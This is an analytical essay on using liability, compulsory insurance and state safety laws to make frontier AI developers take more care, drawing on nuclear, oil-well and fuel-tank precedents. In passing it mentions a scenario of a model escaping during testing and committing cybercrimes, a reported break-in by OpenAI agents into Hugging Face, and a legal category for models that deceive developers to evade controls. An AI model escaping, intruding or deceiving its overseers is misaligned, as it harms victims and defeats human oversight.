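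Federal licensing makes it even harder to measure what INPO achieved. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the NRC can revoke an operator's licence if peer pressure fails. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, INPO leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC, which led to the firing of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. Neil Gunningham and Rees have argued that the industry keeps policing itself partly because the government might otherwise regulate it more heavily. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after 1979. Every American reactor was subject to both systems, so they can't be compared with plants overseen by INPO alone.

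American Nuclear Insurers was already insuring operators for harm to the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Trout takes this as some evidence that a mutual is better than an ordinary insurer at making firms look after one another's interests, though nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the earlier insurance.

Shared exposure gives operators a reason to correct a careless colleague, but it can also encourage secrecy, because bad publicity about one operator can hurt the others. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. INPO also usually keeps its safety index private.

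### Small oil producers in Texas

Price-Anderson provides little evidence about poor firms, since nuclear operators are mostly large utilities. In oil and gas production, however, small firms run many of the wells, and some have only one, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to keep it from polluting groundwater or leaking methane. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. A small producer can avoid that cost by going bankrupt.

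A 2001 Texas law closed much of this escape route by requiring producers to buy private cover. This was usually a bond, under which a financial company pays for the cleanup if the producer does not. Unlike an ordinary insurer, that company can then try to recover the money from the producer. The American Economic Association explains that the price depended on the producer's finances and safety record.

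Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the law's effect. Large producers could already pay for the damage they caused, so the law should have changed their behavior much less than it changed small producers' behavior. Comparing the two groups helps separate the law's effect from changes in oil prices or technology that affected everyone.

The small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. In an earlier working-paper version, Boomhower estimated that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut oil production by about 4% on average. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower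 suggests that it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

The bonds were small. Texas required $25,000 from a producer with up to ten wells, which might not cover the cost of plugging even one. The requirement seems to have worked anyway, perhaps because a producer with a bad record struggled to find a company that would issue its bond at an affordable price. If so, a modest insurance requirement could make a careless follower take more care or leave the market, even though the cover would pay for only a fraction of the damage from a disaster.

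Firms can also get around liability by selling the assets that create it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American oil and gas companies often sell wells, especially low-earning ones, which are particularly likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The sold wells later produce about as much as comparable wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could likewise move a dangerous model into a subsidiary with few assets, so an insurance requirement would have to apply to any company that runs or releases the model, however few its assets.

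### Fuel tanks

Underground tanks at gas stations leak, and many of the owners are too small to pay for the cleanup. In the late 1980s the federal government required owners to show that they could pay to clean up leaks and compensate their neighbors. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up programs to cover owners cheaply. But, as the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains, the programs did not charge more for riskier tanks, so the owner of an old, rusting tank could keep using it without paying for the extra danger.

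Michigan later ended its program, so owners there had to turn to private insurers, while Illinois and Indiana kept their programs. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used such differences between states to estimate the effect of private insurance. Switching to private insurance reduced costly leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400m, or roughly $130,000 per leak avoided. Private insurers made it expensive to keep a leak-prone tank, so owners closed or replaced such tanks before they failed.

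Both policies guaranteed money for cleanup, so the improvement came from how insurers set their prices. This is a real case of the contrast in the worked example between a policy whose price depends on the safeguard and one whose price does not.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why other remedies can fail with small tank owners. Fines after a leak do not deter a firm that can declare bankruptcy, and firms ignore safety mandates that agencies do not enforce. Insurance can work in both situations because the firm pays premiums before any leak, and the insurer risks its own money when it decides whether to inspect.

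This is better evidence than the nuclear case that compulsory cover can change the behavior of firms with few assets. But leaks are common and an insurer can look up a tank's age and material, whereas no insurer has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

### Friedman's pool for AI developers

Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. He calls this *shared residual liability*. He bases it on state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurance companies pay the claims of one that has failed.

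Nuclear operators pay equal shares, but each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar formula to charge banks. A developer rated as safer would owe less when another developer had an accident.

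If the follower in the worked example shared a pool with only the leader, the leader would have to pay the $18bn that the follower could not. The $150m safeguard on the follower's model would cut the leader's expected payment for the follower's accidents from $360m to $90m. The follower would save only $30m by installing the safeguard, so it still wouldn't fund the safeguard alone, but the leader would now gain by contributing the missing $120m.

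The leader might do even better by publishing its research. Suppose it has already built the safeguard, and a clear account of the method would let the follower copy it for $20m. The follower would then install the safeguard to save $30m, and the leader's expected payments would fall by $270m. Friedman's pool therefore rewards a developer for research that makes its rivals safer, unlike ordinary liability and safety mandates.

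The leader would also want to check that the follower had installed the safeguard and kept it switched on. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better cover to members that take more precautions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also includes a mutual of frontier developers among the institutions that might cover AI catastrophes.

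With several leaders in the pool, each has less reason to act. If five of them would split the $18bn equally, the safeguard would save each one $54m, so none would pay the missing $120m alone. Three of them could split that cost and come out ahead, but each would rather leave it to the others. This is free-riding again, now on supervising the follower. A handful of AI companies could probably solve this problem more easily than the owners of 95 reactors, but Trout doubts that shared liability alone would be enough, because the nuclear industry had a very similar arrangement in 1975 and still waited for an accident before acting.

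The pool could create moral hazard, because a follower might take more risks if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's main answer is that the pool should pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. The follower would still stand to lose its whole $2bn, so it would have no less reason to take care than without the pool.

Friedman worries that this rule could destroy a company close to a major safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. The pool could instead start paying after a fixed amount, such as the first $500m. But the $10m filter, which the follower would have bought under ordinary strict liability, would then save it only $5m in liability, so it would leave the filter out. Friedman suggests treating the pool's payments as loans, which would restore the incentive if the follower actually had to repay them. He also considers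 letting an official decide when to spare a firm, but every failing developer would then have a reason to claim that it was indispensable.

Friedman adds that his pool would move the unpaid loss from the public to other developers, who are better able to prevent it. This is a good argument for having rich members monitor poor ones, but a disaster as costly as COVID-19 would bankrupt the whole pool. Friedman cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16tn.

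The formula for dividing the bill seems weaker. Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, so a follower with a small model could owe a small share even if it had no safeguards. A leader that spent $150m on safety would not lower its share unless the formula took safeguards into account. Friedman's own objection to audit rules based on model size also applies here. A mutual insurer that inspected its members could set fairer shares, as NEIL does using INPO's inspections.

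Competitors that meet to discuss safety can also agree to delay releases, raise prices or adopt a weak standard that suits them all. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under existing antitrust law, but he would allow Congress to add an explicit exemption. Any exemption would have to be narrow. American nuclear operators mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost few customers by helping one another, whereas AI developers sell similar products to the same people.

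The pool would also give every member a stake in defeating the victims' lawsuits. If the follower lost in court, the leader could owe $18bn, so the leader might help pay for the follower's defense or press it to settle quietly, as the nuclear operators did. Friedman accepts that his plan needs effective liability law, because members have nothing to fear if courts rarely hold any of them responsible. He does not address the risk that the pool would lobby for weaker liability law, or for a cap like the one in Price-Anderson.

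**Keeping rivals out.** The leader expects to pay $90m for the follower's accidents even after the follower installs the safeguard, and it also loses customers to the follower. The leader would be better off if the follower released nothing. If the leaders controlled a mutual that every developer had to join, they could demand tests that only a large company could afford. An independent body could hear appeals from rejected firms, but it would need enough expertise to judge whether an expensive test improves safety or just keeps smaller firms out.

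If a pool of leading AI developers paid for accidents caused by firms outside it, its members would be insuring firms they could not inspect. If it did not, an outsider would be as judgment-proof as before, and the leaders would have no financial reason to help it install a safeguard. They might even keep their best safety tools for members. Firms would have a reason to stay just below the size at which they had to join, and a foreign developer might ignore the requirement entirely. Price-Anderson avoids this problem because nobody can legally run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence, and the licence requires its holder to join the shared layer. An AI pool would need a similar rule against releasing a frontier model without joining, which would itself be an ex ante mandate.

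## Compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers

Private insurers made gas station owners replace tanks that were likely to leak. Trout argues that insurers could also make frontier AI developers more careful, but only if lawmakers require the right kind of policy. He works for an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but he finished the research before joining and without its funding.

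### When insurance makes a firm more careful

Moral hazard grows with the amount of coverage, but an insurer can counteract it by charging careless firms more, inspecting the firms it insures, requiring a deductible, or refusing coverage until a firm adopts a safeguard. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout points out that this can happen only where firms take too little care to begin with and the insurer has a better incentive than they do. Individual drivers, for example, had little reason to pay for research into safer cars. A few large insurers paid for most drivers' crashes, so they funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people.

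The market already punishes developers for accidents that hurt their own customers, so he sees the most room for improvement in rare disasters that hurt outsiders. In December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he published one such example, in which a model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

Insurance also depends on effective liability law. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) criticize California's advisers for suggesting that insurance could make AI companies internalize their costs without such law.

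The type of liability also matters, because under negligence an insurer can reduce its losses either by making models safer or by making carelessness harder to prove. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence against it. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, which would leave less to dispute in court.

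However, strict liability would make the insurance more expensive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that potential victims could be worse off if the extra cost of insuring against their injuries exceeded the gain in safety. This objection seems strongest when the victims are also customers, who would pay for the insurance through higher prices. It has less force for the business ruined by the worm, because that business never bought the follower's product.

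### Which developers could pay $20bn

In earlier work, Trout and Weil each treated inability to pay damages as the main reason to make AI developers insure. To see how serious the problem is, Trout asks whether each developer could pay a sudden $20bn judgment. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most cover any company can buy. The largest single policies provide a few billion dollars of cover, and some companies hold several.

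Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass this test easily. Trout put their assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They planned to spend a combined total of about $725bn on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

In mid-2025, Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay by raising more money, but he wasn't sure. Both have grown much larger since. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65bn at the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). In September, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Investors had valued it at $300bn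 when Trout wrote.

A developer with high revenue and a high valuation may still lack the profits or cash to pay a large judgment. But a company that can raise $30bn could probably pay a $20bn judgment, unless the accident scared off its investors. Both leading developers now look more likely to be able to pay that much than they did in 2025.

Smaller firms are much less able to pay large damages. Trout thought a $20bn liability could plausibly bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, which had yearly revenues of roughly $30m and $100m in mid-2025. Character Technologies listed assets of no more than $100m when it filed for bankruptcy in 2026. Trout agrees that insurance should substantially reduce the judgment-proof problem for firms like these.

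Trout's test applies only up to the limit of commercial insurance, so a firm could pass it and still be unable to pay for a disaster as costly as COVID-19.

### Why Trout ranks the race above inability to pay

Trout thinks developers take too little care more because of the race for market share and the spillovers of safety research than because they may be unable to pay damages. He concluded, to his own surprise, that insurers could do more good by addressing problems other than inability to pay.

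A race can weaken liability even for a rich firm. Suppose, in the worked example, that strict liability applies and that installing the $150m safeguard would delay the leader's release by a month, during which a rival would take customers worth $200m in profit. The safeguard now costs the leader $350m and still saves it only $300m in expected damages, so the leader skips it. The public loses much less than $200m from the delay because the customers can use the rival's model instead, so the safeguard may well still be worth buying for the public.

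If every developer had to install the safeguard before release, the leader would no longer lose a month to its rival. Either a regulator or an insurer that covered all developers could impose that requirement, so this part of Trout's argument supports safety mandates as much as insurance. He says he cannot compare the two in depth.

Courts are poorly placed to deal with the race directly, as Weil also concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

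As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers do too little, but it doesn't separate the effect of the race from that of limited liability. To judge which matters more, Trout relies mainly on a thought experiment. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident, and guesses that they would not.

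He may be right about the leaders, though OpenAI slowed development after the July breach. The ranking is less convincing for a follower with $2bn in assets, which would skip the $150m safeguard even if it had no competitors.

Suppose a new safety method would cost $300m to develop and would reduce expected damages by $100m for each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would expect to save $500m, so it would have reason to fund the research. It could spread the cost over their premiums and refuse to cover any developer that did not use the method.

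A follower would then help pay for research that it now gets for free, which neither a damages award nor a compulsory test makes it do. It would also have no financial reason to forgo the method, because it would pay its premium either way. But insurers would fund only research that makes their customers' existing products safer. Trout does not expect them to pay for speculative new ways of building AI, so he would keep public research grants.

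Like van der Merwe and colleagues, Trout thinks the developers in the greatest hurry are probably those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would base their premiums on its own estimate of the risk, and they would have to pay before any accident happened.

### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout compares two kinds of insurance requirement.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
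| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including a firm's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with high credit ratings |

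Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete for customers. Trout expects them to sell policies first and learn from the claims later. That can work for frequent losses such as chatbot errors, but insurers can't wait for several catastrophes to learn how to price them. Insurers would also have many small customers, with too little at stake in each to justify a thorough inspection.

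Large technology companies would satisfy the broad mandate through a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. The risk then stays within the company, and no independent insurer loses money if the company's safeguards fail. A captive also has no reason to fund research that helps rivals. Trout would therefore bar pure captives, even for firms rich enough to pay any likely judgment.

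His preference for the narrow mandate does not obviously serve his employer. He says policies from AIUC and its competitors so far cover only small and medium-sized accidents, and a broad mandate would presumably bring these companies more customers.

A serious problem with the narrow mandate is that nobody may be willing to sell the policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at premiums of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500m. He does not want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development, so he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers could not agree on one, the government could threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects the association to charge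 more than a mutual would, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

Either body would probably be the only insurer for these risks. Trout sees this as an advantage, because competing insurers can copy one another's research and win customers by charging less. A single insurer keeps the benefit of what it learns. It would also depend so heavily on a few large customers that it would have to study their systems closely. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as bodies in the nuclear industry have done.

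The minimum cover of $2bn would be too small to change the follower's decision through price alone, since the break-even amount under strict liability was $8bn. With a $2bn policy, the $150m safeguard would save the follower only $60m, half in premiums and half in its own expected losses. The insurer would therefore have to make the safeguard a condition of cover. But this would save the insurer only $30m in expected claims, and a competitor could attract the follower by dropping the condition. A mutual would have a stronger reason to insist, because its other members would suffer if the follower's accident turned the public against the whole industry.

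### The precedent of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the disappointing history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand that market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers renew policies every year, so they seemed likely to keep up with hackers better than regulators could.

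The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers still base their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. They also give companies long security questionnaires, and the answers can be misleading. A company may truthfully report that it requires more than a password to log in, but have forgotten to turn on that requirement for some old accounts. A surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020.

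Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI insurers will have even more trouble. Data on past accidents is scarce and goes out of date quickly. Few insurers have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe, and those competing in a growing market will be reluctant to pay for it. Some may prefer not to collect detailed records of accidents, because plaintiffs could use the records against the insurers' customers.

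Setting premiums by revenue would have the same weakness as the formula for Friedman's pool. A small follower with no safeguards could pay less than a large leader that had spent heavily on safety.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and reports of harm. They admit regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but they think waiting for insurers wastes time. In cybersecurity, ten years passed between the 2012 meeting and a federal law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks.

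Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also partly credits insurers with making that measure standard. Trout adds that testers can cheaply attack a working AI model to find weaknesses, whereas nobody could safely stage a nuclear meltdown as a test.

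Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when a destructive attack called NotPetya cost insurers about $3bn, claims across the industry still came to only about a third of premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough overall, but not that their customers became harder to hack. Trout acknowledges that the industry's profitability is little evidence of how well insurers price an individual company's risk. He argues that crude premiums still help, because they rise as a developer grows and so discourage it from releasing too much too soon.

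The evidence from cyber insurance counts mainly against Trout's broad mandate, under which many insurers would compete for many customers. It is weaker evidence against a single specialized insurer with a few very large customers. According to Trout, Schwarcz himself accepted in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses. But a new AI mutual would have to judge safeguards that few people outside the developers understand.

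### What developers could buy in 2026

Most older business policies do not mention AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect them to cover common AI problems such as invented facts or copyright violations. The policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim.

Insurers have started to exclude AI more explicitly. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which supplies standard wording for American policies, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. He wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about.

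Other insurers see an opportunity, and *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) lists several kinds of policy they sell. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers cover fraud that uses AI-generated voices or video. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo compete with AIUC to help price these risks.

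These amounts are all far smaller than the harms at issue. NotPetya cost about $10bn worldwide, including uninsured losses. Trout expects insurers to sell one developer at most about $500m of catastrophe coverage, which would pay for 5% of NotPetya's cost and 2.5% of the $20bn accident in the worked example.

### Weil's case for making developers insure

Weil does not expect the market to close this gap on its own, because judgment-proof developers have little reason to insure voluntarily. According to Trout, Weil would have compulsory insurance pay only after the developer's own assets run out, as in the main version of Friedman's pool.

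Weil thinks insurers can set a price without knowing the exact chance of an accident. They insured satellites before anyone had records of satellite losses. For AI, they could look at how much computing power a developer uses, how its models perform in safety tests and how widely it releases them. They would charge extra where the risk was unclear, so a follower that refused to test its model would pay more than one that could show good results. Liability can make developers reluctant to look for danger, and this difference in price would partly correct that.

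Insurers could also respond to new models much faster than courts. Weil proposes that each policy cover the developer's whole business for a year, rather than a single model. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment, and the insurer could demand changes before continuing coverage.

Weil accepts that this fails for the largest disasters, because insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $10bn would lose the same amount in a $20bn disaster as in a $2tn one, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He would also keep some public oversight of the most extreme risks.

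He hopes that many precautions against smaller losses will also reduce the extreme risks, but an insurer might find it cheaper to prevent only the small accidents, as with the patch in the earlier near-miss example.

Two other proposals go beyond ordinary insurance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. Followers would pay for the danger they create even if a disaster never came, but the fees would depend heavily on answers from people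 with a stake in keeping them low.

### Who could capture the insurer

Weil favors insurers over paid auditors mainly because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Developers would usually choose and pay their auditors, much as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would choose their insurers too, but an insurer that charged too little would have to pay the resulting claims. This incentive is weaker for rare disasters, because a manager can collect premiums for years and leave before the claims arrive. Trout's requirement that insurers have high credit ratings is meant to discourage such underpricing.

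Insurers could also lobby for weaker liability law to reduce the claims they pay. Trout thinks this danger is modest because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side. He also cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

Under negligence law, a single insurer covering every developer would want followers to catch up with common practice but might discourage leaders from improving on it. One leader's new filter can make every developer without it look careless, so the insurer might have to pay more claims. Trout recognizes this danger and gives it as another reason to prefer strict liability.

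Few people could run such an insurer. According to the author notes in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani is on the board of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic and is on the board of the Center for AI Safety. These connections bring expertise and are not evidence of wrongdoing. But an insurer might rely on METR's tests to decide which developers to cover, and borrowing engineers from the leading developers would create even closer ties.

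Incumbents could also use the price of insurance to keep followers out. At 6% to 10% of the limit, a $2bn policy would cost $120m to $200m. In the worked example, the expected claims on that policy are only $40m without the safeguard and $10m with it. A follower might be unable to afford the policy even if its model was well worth the risk. Weil says the system is working when a developer cannot afford its premium, but that is true only if the premium is close to the harm the insurer expects.

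Letting large companies use captives would make this worse, because they could avoid the high prices their smaller rivals had to pay. Trout's ban on captives would put large and small developers in the same market, and he suggests that smaller developers could hold less cover if they do less. American antitrust law would also stop a mutual from arbitrarily refusing to admit a developer.

A mutual could still admit a follower and overcharge it. Trout is reassured that no single member would control the board, but several leaders could share an interest in hindering followers. Insurers already report their prices to state regulators, who could look for premiums unrelated to risk. This would require some of the technical expertise that Weil hopes regulators can do without.

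## State and federal safety mandates in the United States

American legislators have mostly chosen to regulate frontier developers directly instead of requiring them to carry insurance. California's legislature passed the first major bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It combined a duty of care before release with penalties after harm, and late amendments shifted the emphasis toward the penalties.

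### SB 1047 and its amendments

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100m of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test it and take reasonable care to keep it from causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500m of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

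To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of firms with comparably powerful models. The leading firms' practices would have become a standard for other developers, much as they can in a negligence case.

The original bill let the state's attorney general seek a fine whenever a developer broke these rules. The August amendments limited fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked legislators to rely more on penalties imposed after harm occurred. The amendments also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models but kept the duty of care before release, which the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce.

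The change mattered because a fine that depends on an accident deters very little. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so the follower in the worked example could owe $30m if it had spent $300m on computing power. If the fine did not require harm and the chance of detection was 50%, the expected fine for skipping the $150m safeguard would be $15m. If the fine requires an accident, the expected fine falls to $450,000, because skipping the safeguard raises the chance of an accident by only 1.5 percentage points. A follower that had caused $20bn of harm would also have no money left to pay the fine.

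Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that it singled out models by cost and size, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* treats as its successor. SB 53 also relies on model size and adds a test of the developer's revenue.

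### Three state laws on one template

New York and Illinois followed California in passing frontier AI safety laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template. They apply to *frontier models*, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and impose most duties only on *large frontier developers*, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500m in the previous calendar year.

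| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties before release | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a summary of risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
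| Who may sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits a year later |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the amended law. It counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100m on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of revenue, and barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments brought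 in California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m. They also appear to have removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

New York kept a feature that California lacks, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This office may keep pace with the technology better than a fixed statute, though it will also give the developers it regulates a single place to lobby.

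The Illinois law passed the House 110-0 and the Senate 52-5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the yearly independent audit as its main advance over the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The fines in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

None of these laws gives accident victims a new right to sue for damages. California's SB 53 preserves their existing rights, so a developer that complies with it can still be liable for negligence.

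### Developers write their own safety rules

The unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety plan must cover. The plan must describe, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not require a specific safeguard for any of the ten subjects.

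The closest the law comes to this is requiring developers to follow their own plans. If the leader's plan includes a filter for questions about biological weapons, the leader breaks the law by switching the filter off. A follower whose plan only requires it to review the risk and respond appropriately can leave the filter out. Compulsory testing also depends on the developer's plan. When developers release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing the risk assessments they carried out under their plan, so a vague plan can lead to a thin assessment.

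This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less. Some provisions counter that incentive. The plan must describe how the developer incorporates industry-consensus best practices, which is difficult for a firm that ignores them. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

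Illinois's audit checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents and then publish a redacted version of the report. The audit should make broken promises much easier to detect. It doesn't address safeguards the developer never promised, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good enough.

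Disclosure may still influence a developer through the courts. A business ruined by a computer worm could show a jury that the follower's published plan was much weaker than the leader's. An insurer could make the same comparison when setting a premium. However, the most sensitive documents stay confidential. California exempts from its public records law incident reports and the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state. This exemption may make developers more candid with the state, but it doesn't help victims or rival developers.

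**Near misses.** These laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, so they avoid one weakness of a duty triggered by release. But they define a reportable incident narrowly. In California and Illinois, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone. The breach might have qualified under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applied.

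### Followers below the thresholds

California's legislators knowingly left followers out of SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, they say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but add that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

A rule that applies only to rich firms is hard for leading firms to use against smaller rivals. An analysis of California's SB 53 by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. The bill's costs would fall on large companies, including Anthropic.

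But the revenue threshold exempts many of the firms most likely to skip safeguards. A follower typically spends heavily on training before it earns much, and a firm with little revenue usually has little to lose in court. The state laws put their heaviest duties on companies that resemble the leader in the worked example, and that leader would buy the safeguard under strict liability alone.

Trout's figures for mid-2025 put the revenues of two followers, Mistral and Cohere, far below the threshold of $500m a year. Unless their revenues have since passed it, neither would have to write a safety plan, even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test therefore exempts followers that probably can't pay damages. It does cover Meta, whose recent models have generally trailed the leaders' but which has revenue far above the threshold and can pay damages.

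A developer that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, however, SB 53 authorizes fines only against large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to fine a smaller one for ignoring these duties.

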